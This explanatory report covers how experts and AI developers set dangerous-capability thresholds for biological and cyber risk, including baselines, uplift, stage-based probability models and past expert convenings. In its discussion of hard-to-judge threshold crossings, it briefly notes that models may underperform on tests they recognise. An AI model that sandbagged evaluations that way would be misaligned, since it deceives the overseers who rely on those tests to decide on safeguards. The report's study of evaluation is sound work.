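# Using expert panels to set dangerous-capability thresholds for AI: procedures, disagreements and reliability

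## What a capability threshold is and why experts are asked to set it

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers further assessment or safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Most of the thresholds concern a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to automate AI research. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to state the point at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks.

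Somebody has to choose the level, often before a test for the capability exists. Developers and governments commonly turn to expert convenings, especially in biology. These are organised consultations of specialists, and they range from one-day roundtables to surveys in several rounds.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that someone could use to cause severe harm. The same ability usually has good uses too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. So it is rarely useful to ask only whether a model has the ability. A developer also needs a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and where AI would help.

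A threshold also needs a baseline for comparison. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with a specified set of other resources. The baseline is that set of resources, or the success rate people reach with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND in which some participants planned a biological attack with the internet alone and others had a language model too. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, so it detected no uplift from the models of that time over an internet baseline. If RAND had given the comparison group only a textbook, the other group's plans might have counted as a large uplift.

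The date of the baseline also matters. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that if models are compared with current tools, each new one can seem to add little danger even as the absolute danger grows, and that if they are compared with the tools of a past year, the baseline gradually becomes outdated.

An evaluation is a procedure for gathering evidence about whether a model has a given capability. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions. In others, specialists try to get the model to give harmful help (red-teaming), or researchers compare people who have access to the model with people who do not (an uplift study).

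### What a threshold triggers

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described the policy's original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse and theft of the model. It activated one set of these safeguards in May 2025, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons.

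OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and that Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A threshold can have effects before a model reaches it. OpenAI says that it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts when its models approached High in biology in June 2025. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, in September 2026.

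These consequences are unsettled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a table that pairs capability thresholds with mitigations, but these are recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what the company plans to do on its own.

### Four kinds of threshold

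Capability thresholds are one of four kinds of threshold in use. The four kinds differ in how close the measured quantity is to actual harm and in how easy it is to measure.

A risk threshold states what probability and severity of harm is considered unacceptable. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are the most principled kind of threshold, but their weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little incident data for advanced AI, so the estimates rest on modelling and judgment. They add that a company bound by a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates.

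A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. General-purpose models above it are classed as posing "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. Compute is easy to count, and even to forecast before training. But it is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

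Capability thresholds fall between these two. The most common example in biology is a model that can significantly help people with limited scientific training to make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this kind of ability, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well prepared society is. A threshold that ignores these factors can be too strict or too lax.

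An outcome-based threshold is defined by how far a model would advance a scenario that ends in harm. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, for instance, refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios. This ties the threshold more closely to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and harder to test. The choice between an outcome-based threshold and a capability threshold can also affect whether a model crosses it. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's High threshold for cyber depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the extra harm expected, so a single model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

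Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. To do this, companies need some estimate of how risk rises with capability.

### Why data do not settle the matter in biology

Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm done by a success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it.

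For cyberattacks, experts can consult existing records. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. This total is a lower bound, and one estimate puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers can also measure something close to $P$ by testing a model on a practice network, and they can repeat the test with each new model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10.

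In biology, all three terms are missing. Anterola and colleagues describe the rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era as "effectively zero". Nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack of this kind, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. They call the difference from cyber one of kind, not degree. This is probably a little too strong, because cyber estimates also contain plenty of guesswork. In their own cyber model, they fitted the breakdown by type of attack to add up to the global total and supplied their own figures for how access restrictions change the harm. But new breach reports and insurance claims can be used to correct bad cyber estimates, and no comparable data exist for sophisticated biological attacks.

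Cases of suspected misuse do not provide a rate of attacks. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five cases in which the company banned practicing scientists whose work could have supported weapons development. Anthropic said the cases were evidence of what its models can do, but could not show that anyone would use that ability for a weapon, or that these people meant harm.

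An experiment can't replace the missing history either. No one could responsibly run the decisive one, which would give untrained volunteers a model and count how many produced a working weapon. Researchers instead use written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and someone then has to judge how well success on these predicts success at making a weapon.

Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so these tests no longer give strong evidence either way about whether the risk is low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

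OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on an expert meeting held with the UK AI Security Institute, records the objection that AI is not a special case, since nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that thresholds must wait for data, but the data are still missing, so people have to estimate the numbers. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert judgment as a central source for biological baselines. They warn that a careful procedure can refine the experts' estimates and attach ranges to them but cannot validate them against attacks that have never happened.

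### Four jobs under one name

"Setting a threshold" covers at least four tasks: naming the hazardous capabilities, setting a level, translating a test score into risk, and judging whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. A panel may do any of them, but the evidence so far is much better for naming capabilities than for the other tasks.

Developers agree fairly well on which risks to cover. The Frontier Model Forum compared six companies' frameworks as of May 2025 and found slight variations on the same core worry in biology, that AI could substantially help non-experts. Participants at the OECD meeting also noted that developers concentrate on a similar group of risks. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company considers feedback from independent specialists, industry bodies and governments when assessing which risks to cover. The agreement could still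 be shallower than it looks, and participants at the OECD meeting warned of groupthink.

The six companies share a concern about uplift, but they describe the level that matters with words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment about what those words mean. Two companies could therefore adopt the same sentence and act on it at quite different levels of uplift, and a reader of their frameworks could not tell.

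Translating a test score into a risk is harder still. By spring 2026 the best models scored about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. But an attack also requires materials and hands-on skill, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. A model that doubles a one-in-a-million chance raises it only to two in a million. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Estimating the risk from the score therefore requires knowing the starting probability and how far a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back. A virologist who writes excellent test questions may know neither. Anterola and colleagues tried to complete the calculation for biology but did not reach a usable number. They found no test that was hard enough for current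 models, accepted across the field, and broad enough to cover the whole route to harm.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the line is numerical. Anthropic tested how much its models helped people produce laboratory protocols, having fixed a signal level of 2 times the baseline score in advance. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, but the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so 1.97 may be indistinguishable from 2 or from 1.82. Models may also underperform on tests they recognise. Because of such doubts, both Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards as a precaution, without claiming to know that a model had crossed a threshold. The problem also arises outside biology. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that ruling out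 its threshold for automated AI research requires assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is the clearest case of naming a capability successfully without successfully judging whether a model has reached it. Hardly anyone disputes that this capability is worth watching. But in April 2026 the company wrote that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave the significant help that the threshold describes. It still judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, reasoning that the literal wording did not match the risk it had in mind, and it revised the threshold in May. When a developer reports that it consulted experts on a threshold, readers should therefore ask which of the four jobs the experts did.

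### The factual part and the value part

Even a panel that knew everything about biology, attackers and AI models could not set a capability threshold from that knowledge alone. It could say how many more people could mount an attack with a given capability, how often they would succeed, and how many people would die, but the threshold also depends on how much risk to accept.

Koessler and colleagues break the question of acceptable risk into three trade-offs. The first is between a technology's harms and its benefits. The second is how much weight to give the cost of reducing a risk. The third is how many false alarms to accept, under uncertainty, to avoid one missed danger.

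In older industries, technical knowledge has done little to settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. A British body regulating the transport of dangerous substances set the most lenient limit, and a Swiss office responsible for fixed installations and tunnels set the strictest. Differences between the activities presumably explain some of this hundred-thousandfold gap, but probably not all of it, and more engineering probably wouldn't close it.

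Experts can answer the factual part, within the limits of the data, but a virologist has no more standing to decide how much risk is acceptable than anyone else who would bear it. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the acceptable level, and they mention public consultation as one way to involve others, as US nuclear regulators did. On the broader question of how far AI may surpass human intelligence, OpenAI's leaders similarly hold that society should decide, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

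In practice the two parts are easy to mix up. The OECD account calls thresholds "laden with value judgements" and warns that putting a threshold into numbers can hide those judgements, but words can hide them too. If a panel is asked whether a model gives "significant" uplift, two members who expect the same consequences can give opposite answers because one tolerates more risk, and in the record this will look like a disagreement about biology. Asking how many people in a hundred would succeed with and without the model at least limits the members to the part they know about.

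## Turning a general worry into a question experts can answer

Before experts can estimate how many people in a hundred would succeed with a model's help, someone has to specify who those people are, what they are trying to do and what they would use without the model. Companies' published thresholds specify only some of these details.

### What the published thresholds leave open

In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what those actors could get without the model. The closest threshold in Anthropic's current policy, dated July 2026, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

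Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. When the Frontier Model Forum compiled its members' thresholds in May 2025, Google DeepMind's biological level concerned significant help to a "low-resourced actor". The company has since changed the wording to refer to additional expected harm.

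| | OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Anthropic, non-novel weapons (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (wording of May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | A low-resourced actor |
| How much help | "Meaningful" | "Significantly" | "Significantly", with a "substantial" increase in ability |
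| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | Creating a known threat | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Causing a mass casualty event |

None of the three companies gives a number for the amount of help. OpenAI defines "novice", but so broadly that a first-year student and a microbiology graduate might both count. "Low-resourced" seems to be about money and equipment more than training, so a poor but expert virologist could qualify. OpenAI's "novice" could fit either of two skill levels that Microsoft's thresholds of May 2025 treated differently. Helping someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education, to make a known weapon put a model at Microsoft's High level, while doing the same for a low-skilled person put it at Critical.

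Companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. In May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with "2023-level online resources" and assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise. The equivalent entry in Anthropic's current policy has no baseline, although a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks used a comparison "without generative AI", according to Anterola and colleagues.

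These choices can decide the result. Suppose that 2 groups of attackers in 1,000 would succeed with the tools of 2021, 4 with the chatbots of 2023, and 8 with a new model. The new model quadruples the 2021 success rate but only doubles the 2023 rate. If a company had privately decided that "meaningful" meant tripling, its model would cross the threshold only with the 2021 baseline. It is also unclear whether "2023-level online resources" included that year's chatbots.

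The numbers OpenAI uses to apply its threshold are test scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how the company classified GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, in October 2026. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, OpenAI treats 80% as an indicative threshold for High capability. The model scored 78.3% if its refusals did not count as correct answers and 85.0% if they all did. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because safety training may hide what a model knows. On that basis, the model passed the High mark in three of four evaluations, and the company kept it at High.

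That seems a sensible way to score the test, but someone still had to decide that 80% on an exam corresponds to meaningful help for a novice. Currently, that person usually works for the developer. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 update, criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

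### The claimed consensus on non-experts

Despite these differences, the Frontier Model Forum sees an "emerging consensus" among AI companies and the wider biosafety community that a model crosses a critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need to create biological threats.

The Forum bases this on its comparison of six member companies' frameworks and on discussions with people from universities, industry and government. Its brief doesn't list the participants, the questions they answered or how many agreed, so a reader can't tell whether the experts arrived at the threshold themselves or endorsed what the companies had already published.

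The six companies also did not reach their positions independently. OpenAI notes that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's framework, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Copying a good idea is reasonable, but it makes six similar thresholds weaker evidence than six separate judgments would be.

The Forum finds full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people, although several companies also watch for uplift for highly trained people. It calls the right baseline an open question and suggests that the industry try to agree on what "significant" means. It also doesn't know which combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. Because information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials, it recommends using the threshold mainly to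 trigger further assessment or safeguards.

The Forum's guidance on evidence is also vaguely worded. It lists four groups of tasks to test, from generating ideas to releasing a weapon, and adds autonomous biological research as a fifth. Developers should ask whether a model performs these tasks "significantly better" than baseline resources, which repeats the term the Forum wanted to define. Amazon and Meta add that a model must enable people to do the work "reliably" or "consistently". This is closer to a probability, but "reliably" could mean half the time or nineteen times in twenty.

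### Rewriting one threshold

OpenAI's High threshold is a good one to rewrite because it already has a baseline year. The figures below are invented, and a convener could choose others.

**Actor.** The convener could define "novice" as a group of three people with undergraduate degrees in biology, none of whom has worked in a research laboratory. Some panel members will object that the real danger is a lone amateur or a disaffected professional, and the convener can then ask about those people separately. If the question just says "novice", members will picture different people without realizing it.

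The question has to state the group's resources, here $100,000 and no help from a state. It also has to state what the group can do with the model, including whether safeguards are on and how much computing it can use. On the simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use as their main cyber test, performance improved by up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) instead of 10 million, with no sign of a plateau. They conclude that a threshold that doesn't specify a computing budget is implicitly lenient at higher budgets.

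**Time.** The question gives the group one year, as in Anthropic's earlier wording. Without a limit, an expert who thinks the group would eventually succeed will give a much higher answer than one who imagines it has only a few months.

In the baseline, the group has the search engines, publications and software that were public in 2021. This is easier to write down than to imagine. An experimenter could forbid chatbots but couldn't easily remove everything that has appeared on the web since.

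The question needs to specify an outcome, because OpenAI's threshold covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. If only one group in ten that made a weapon could use it effectively, success rates under the two definitions would differ tenfold. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, so one reasonable outcome is an attack that kills or gravely injures at least 1,000 people. The drawback is that panel members must also judge steps that a biologist may know little about.

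The panel replaces the word "meaningful" with two success rates, one for groups using only the baseline tools and one for groups that also have the model. Both rates are for groups that have already decided to attack. AI might also increase the number of attempts, but people who study terrorism are better placed to judge that.

**Date.** The baseline year fixes the old tools, but the attack itself also needs a date, since suppliers' checks and public health defences change.

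Put together, the question reads:

> Suppose 1,000 groups each make a serious attempt at a biological attack. Each group has three members with undergraduate biology degrees and no laboratory research experience, $100,000, no help from a state, and one year starting on 1 January 2027. How many groups would carry out an attack that kills or gravely injures at least 1,000 people (a) with the search engines, publications and software that were public in 2021, and (b) with the same tools plus model M, with its safeguards off and a stated computing budget? For each case, what are your lowest plausible number, highest plausible number and best estimate?

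If most of the panel thinks the answer is below one in 1,000, the convener should ask about a million groups instead of 1,000, because otherwise most experts will answer zero even when their estimates differ.

This version suits a model that already exists. To set a threshold in advance, the convener has to replace model M with descriptions of several different capabilities and ask about each. One model might answer textbook questions, another might give correct advice when an experiment fails, and a third might plan and adjust months of work with little human input. The answers give a rough curve of risk against capability, which a company needs to base a capability threshold on a risk threshold. Whoever sets the acceptable risk decides whether going from 2 successes to 6 is "significant", so the panel doesn't have to.

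Real attackers vary, so a precise answer about one hypothetical group may reveal little about the total danger. Asking about several scenarios helps, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. Vague wording doesn't avoid the problem, because each expert then privately chooses a scenario.

### Splitting a pathway into stages

Even a clear question can ask for a number that nobody has observed. One common response is to split the route to harm into stages and ask about each. If an attack has $k$ stages and all of them are necessary, its chance of success is

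$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of completing the first stage, $p_2$ is the chance of completing the second for a group that has completed the first, and so on. Each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier stages.

In a hypothetical attack with four stages, A, B, C and D, the chances of success at each stage are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The product is 0.003, so 3 groups in 1,000 succeed. If a model raises the chance at stage A from 0.5 to 1, the overall chance doubles to 0.006. If a different model raises the chance at stage C from 0.1 to 0.4, the overall chance quadruples to 0.012.

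Multiplying the chance of success at any stage by a given factor multiplies the total chance by the same factor. But a probability can't exceed 1, so some stages can improve more than others. Even perfect help at stage A could only double the total, while perfect help at stage C would raise it tenfold. A model could therefore improve greatly on a test of stage A and add little danger, while a gain at C that looks smaller could matter much more. Specialists disagree about which real stage is the bottleneck, which directly affects how much uplift they expect. Improvements at different stages also multiply, so a model that doubles the chances at both B and C quadruples the total, even if neither gain looks alarming alone.

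Sometimes attackers have more than one way through a stage. If any one of several routes is enough, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Anterola and colleagues use this formula in their cyber model for the chance that an attacker gets into a network, for example through a deceptive email or a software flaw. If these routes had success chances of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of getting in would be $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8$, or 0.44. That figure then goes into the longer product as a single stage.

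Splitting the question into stages also lets panel members answer only for the stages they know. When two estimates of the total differ by a factor of ten, the convener can see which stage accounts for the difference.

### Problems with multiplying stages

The product formula is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, but it is hard to get such numbers from people. Suppose half of all groups are capable and have a 0.9 chance at each of two stages, and the other half have a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance at either stage is 0.5, so a panel that multiplies the averages gets 0.25. But most groups that reach the second stage are capable, so the true figure is higher. It is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. With four such stages, the panel would get 0.06 when the true figure is 0.33.

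A model can also change who reaches the later stages. In the two-stage example, suppose it raises the weaker groups' chance at the first stage to 0.9 but gives them no help after that. The success rate across all groups at the first stage rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst who kept the old conditional figure of 0.82 for the second stage would calculate a 0.74 chance of completing both stages. The actual chance is 0.45, up only slightly from 0.41, because most of the newcomers fail at the second stage. This error is a real risk in biology, where a test might show large gains on written plans among people who would then struggle in a laboratory.

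Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model leaves out correlation between stages and doesn't adjust the stage probabilities for the type of attacker. The remedy is to ask about each type of attacker separately, word every question as "of the groups that have got this far, how many would complete the next stage?", and average only at the end. This is laborious, because even three types of attacker, four stages and two conditions (with and without the AI model) require 24 estimates, each with a range.

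Correlation also affects the formula for alternative routes. If two routes each have a 0.3 chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51. If the same lack of skill blocks both, the second route adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.3.

A list of stages can also be wrong. It may leave out a route or include an unnecessary stage, and both mistakes make the danger look smaller than it is. If the invented attack had a second, independent way through stage C, also with a chance of 0.1, the chance at C would be 0.19 and the total 0.0057, nearly twice the original estimate. If stage B turned out to be unnecessary, the total would be 0.015, five times the original. Tests can leave out routes too. The simulated network attack always begins from a fixed entry path, which makes models easier to compare, but the result doesn't cover an attacker's choice of entry.

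To avoid missing a route, the panel usually lists routes before it estimates anything, and people who didn't write the list are invited to look for a way around it. The convener can also include an entry for "some other route" and ask for a direct estimate of the whole attack as a check. If the direct estimate is ten times the product of the separate estimates, the members should discuss why. The list may still be incomplete, because a route nobody has thought of will be missing from the direct estimate too. AI makes this problem worse, because a list drawn from past weapons programmes may omit a route that only becomes practical with a capable model.

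The most common complaint is probably false precision. A result of 0.003 looks like a measurement even if it is based entirely on guesses. If each of the four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could lie anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.048. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total would typically be off by a factor of four. But experts who overrate AI at one stage may well overrate it at the others, and then the errors compound. More stages make this worse. Ten stages with a chance of 0.9 each give a total of 0.35, and ten with 0.8 give 0.11, so a small disagreement at every stage changes the total threefold.

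Exact wording doesn't solve this problem. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger cyber safeguards when its rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky run from triggering them, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. For a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. But they chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever the model has succeeded at least once, so one lucky run would still trigger the safeguards.

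The main defence is to ask experts for a range at every stage, carry the ranges through the multiplication and publish the resulting range. A very wide range is still useful if it shows which stage causes most of the width, because an experiment on that stage would help most.

Anterola and colleagues used their biology model, which they had adapted from Murray and colleagues' 2025 risk-modelling method, in a similar way. The model produced no usable number, as Murray's team had anticipated, so Anterola's team used it to identify which evidence was missing.

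I think splitting the question into parts can help in biology, because some parts are better understood than others. Splitting would only turn one guess into several if every part were as unknown as the whole.

Researchers can test some stages with harmless tasks. When they compare the chance of success with and without a model, the stages it doesn't affect cancel out, provided that the same sort of people reach them. A panel might therefore give a usable estimate of relative uplift without knowing the full probability of an attack, although setting a threshold would still require that probability.

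## Choosing the kind of meeting and who takes part

The format depends on the purpose of the meeting. An expert who answers the question drafted above separately for each stage and type of attacker may have to give 24 estimates, and few people could do that well in an afternoon meeting. An afternoon may be enough if the convener only wants to know what worries people.

Conveners mostly use four formats. At a roundtable, people talk for a day or two. A standing working group brings the same people together repeatedly. In a consultation survey, many people answer a fixed set of questions once, in writing. In a multi-round panel, members give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

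| Format | What it can deliver | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | A list of concerns, new contacts, a first view of where people disagree | A day or two per person, plus travel | People talk without recording a judgment, and the host writes the conclusions |
| Standing working group | Drafts that improve over months, and quick advice when models change | Permanent staff and a long commitment from members | The membership settles and members start to think alike |
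| Consultation survey | Counts of agreement across many people and countries | Weeks of drafting, but little time per respondent | People read the same words differently, or stop halfway |
| Multi-round panel | Numbers with ranges, and the reasons for them | Several hours per member over weeks, and a skilled convener | Members leave between rounds, or give exact answers to a vague question |

Most of the convenings described below were roundtables. None of them produced a numerical capability threshold.

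### What the roundtables produced

RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, came closest to holding a threshold-setting meeting. On 11 February 2025 they brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions in Paris, alongside an international summit on AI. NTI said one goal was a shared framework for understanding which thresholds in AI development present unacceptable biological risks.

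The participants filled in questionnaires beforehand, then met for three sessions, one on risk thresholds and mitigations, one on research priorities, and one on cooperation. Collecting written answers first is an easy safeguard because it records what people thought before a senior colleague spoke.

Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) report in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* that participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They favoured "if–then" thresholds, similar to Anthropic's original commitments, and thought these could work even where nobody can quantify the full risk. RAND's summary page of the same title lists eight proposed actions, including international standards and investment in safe testing environments. Participants endorsed a type of threshold but didn't choose a level, and NTI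 writes that they stressed the importance of technical experts agreeing on red lines. Only one session in three was devoted to thresholds, which left little room to go further.

*Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) illustrates the shortage of time, because it includes the full agenda of a five-hour meeting in Washington on 29 November 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research group on epidemics and biological weapons, asked 51 participants what new legal requirements AI developers should face. The agenda allotted half an hour, or about 35 seconds per person, to the question of which risks are most critical to prevent. The question of how much risk to tolerate shared an hour with two others. The resulting recommendations covered matters such as mandatory testing and legal liability, and the Center describes them as its own views, without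 claiming consensus. Its staff said in a press release that the discussion was about sharing perspectives, which is a sensible aim for a meeting of that length.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, held its roundtable in Washington on 12 June 2025. More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government attended, including staff from two congressional offices. FAS asked them how the AI and biosecurity communities define and assess risk, where advances might open new routes to harm, and what could reduce the danger. Participants received three papers in advance. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) sets out three findings and five policy options, including a rapid way to measure uplift as models change. It adds that participants did not necessarily endorse any of the options.

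The FAS roundtable also produced recommendations but no threshold. Its report attributes views to "several" or "many" participants, so a reader can't tell whether 8 people held a view or 40. A show of hands on a few written statements would have provided the numbers in ten minutes. Timing was another weakness. The report appeared seven months after the roundtable, where one participant had pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

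RAND and the organisation Helena held two workshops in Washington in 2026 for a different purpose. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026) describes the first, held on 14 and 15 January with 22 participants, including AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. In small teams, they designed ways to reduce risk at different points, from AI models to supply chains, and produced a portfolio of mitigations with preliminary plans and a note of how each might fail. RAND reports that at the second workshop, on 7 May, 15 specialists in security, health, AI and foreign policy assessed these mitigations and wrote implementation plans, with measures of success and the resources required.

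Both workshops dealt with what to do about a danger, while a threshold determines when to do it. They did not try to set a threshold, so they are not evidence that experts have agreed on one. Their design would still suit threshold work. RAND and Helena had one group generate technical proposals and a different group, with policy experience, judge whether they were feasible. A convener could similarly separate the factual questions in setting a threshold from the value judgments.

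### Working groups and informal consultation

In autumn 2024 NTI convened two working groups to support its AIxBio Global Forum, an international platform for experts and policymakers that it set up that year. It planned to keep the groups meeting through 2025. Teran reports in an article for NTI that more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations took part across the two opening sessions. Both groups met online, which makes it easier to include people from several countries.

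The group that met on 25 September discussed safeguards for AI tools that design biological molecules and systems. Its recommendations included a standard for recording how people use these tools, to help companies that sell DNA better judge orders. The group that met on 17 October discussed how to spot new risks and evaluate models. Its priorities included standardised evaluations and more third-party testing. Neither group set a capability threshold.

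Unlike a roundtable, a standing group can revisit a threshold when a new model makes the old wording obsolete. One member also valued having colleagues from neighbouring fields, such as laboratory automation, because progress there could make AI more dangerous. But someone has to ask the group to work on thresholds, and NTI's groups had other work.

The simplest option is to phone experts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, credits "conversations with experts" with identifying two broad categories of risk from combining advanced AI models with specialised biological tools. Conversations are a reasonable way to get a short list like this but a poor way to get a number, because different experts may have heard different questions.

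### The survey on thresholds

The OECD and researchers at the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran a broad survey. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 and received answers from 166. Of those invited, 268 came from the OECD's existing network and 111 were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale, scored from −2 to 2. The statements covered AI thresholds in general, not only biology.

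People agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56). They disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), and they also opposed leaving this solely to governments (−0.42). They were much less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, with almost a third neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

The researchers also ran a public consultation with six open questions, which drew 45 participants between July and October 2024. Of these, 12 stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds and 8 stressed consulting the public. The survey and the consultation recorded opinions on how to set thresholds but did not set any.

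Two of the survey's limits would matter to any convener who copied it. About 160 people rated the statements under the first question, but only about 113 rated those under the last. A panel of 166 that lost people in each round at this survey's dropout rate would have 57 left after three rounds. The survey also never asked whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have implied that they were, and some participants questioned that in their free-text answers.

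The OECD's meeting with the UK AI Security Institute, where participants warned of groupthink, also took place at the Paris summit. According to the OECD, people from the nuclear and aviation industries joined Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU's AI Office and two smaller organisations that work on AI risk. The nuclear and aviation participants had experience of writing risk thresholds, which few AI specialists have. None of the organisations named specialises in biology, so the group could discuss what thresholds are for but was poorly suited to choosing one for biological weapons. The meeting ended with a list of open questions about measurement, coordination and how to respond when a model crosses a threshold.

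### Panels that give numbers

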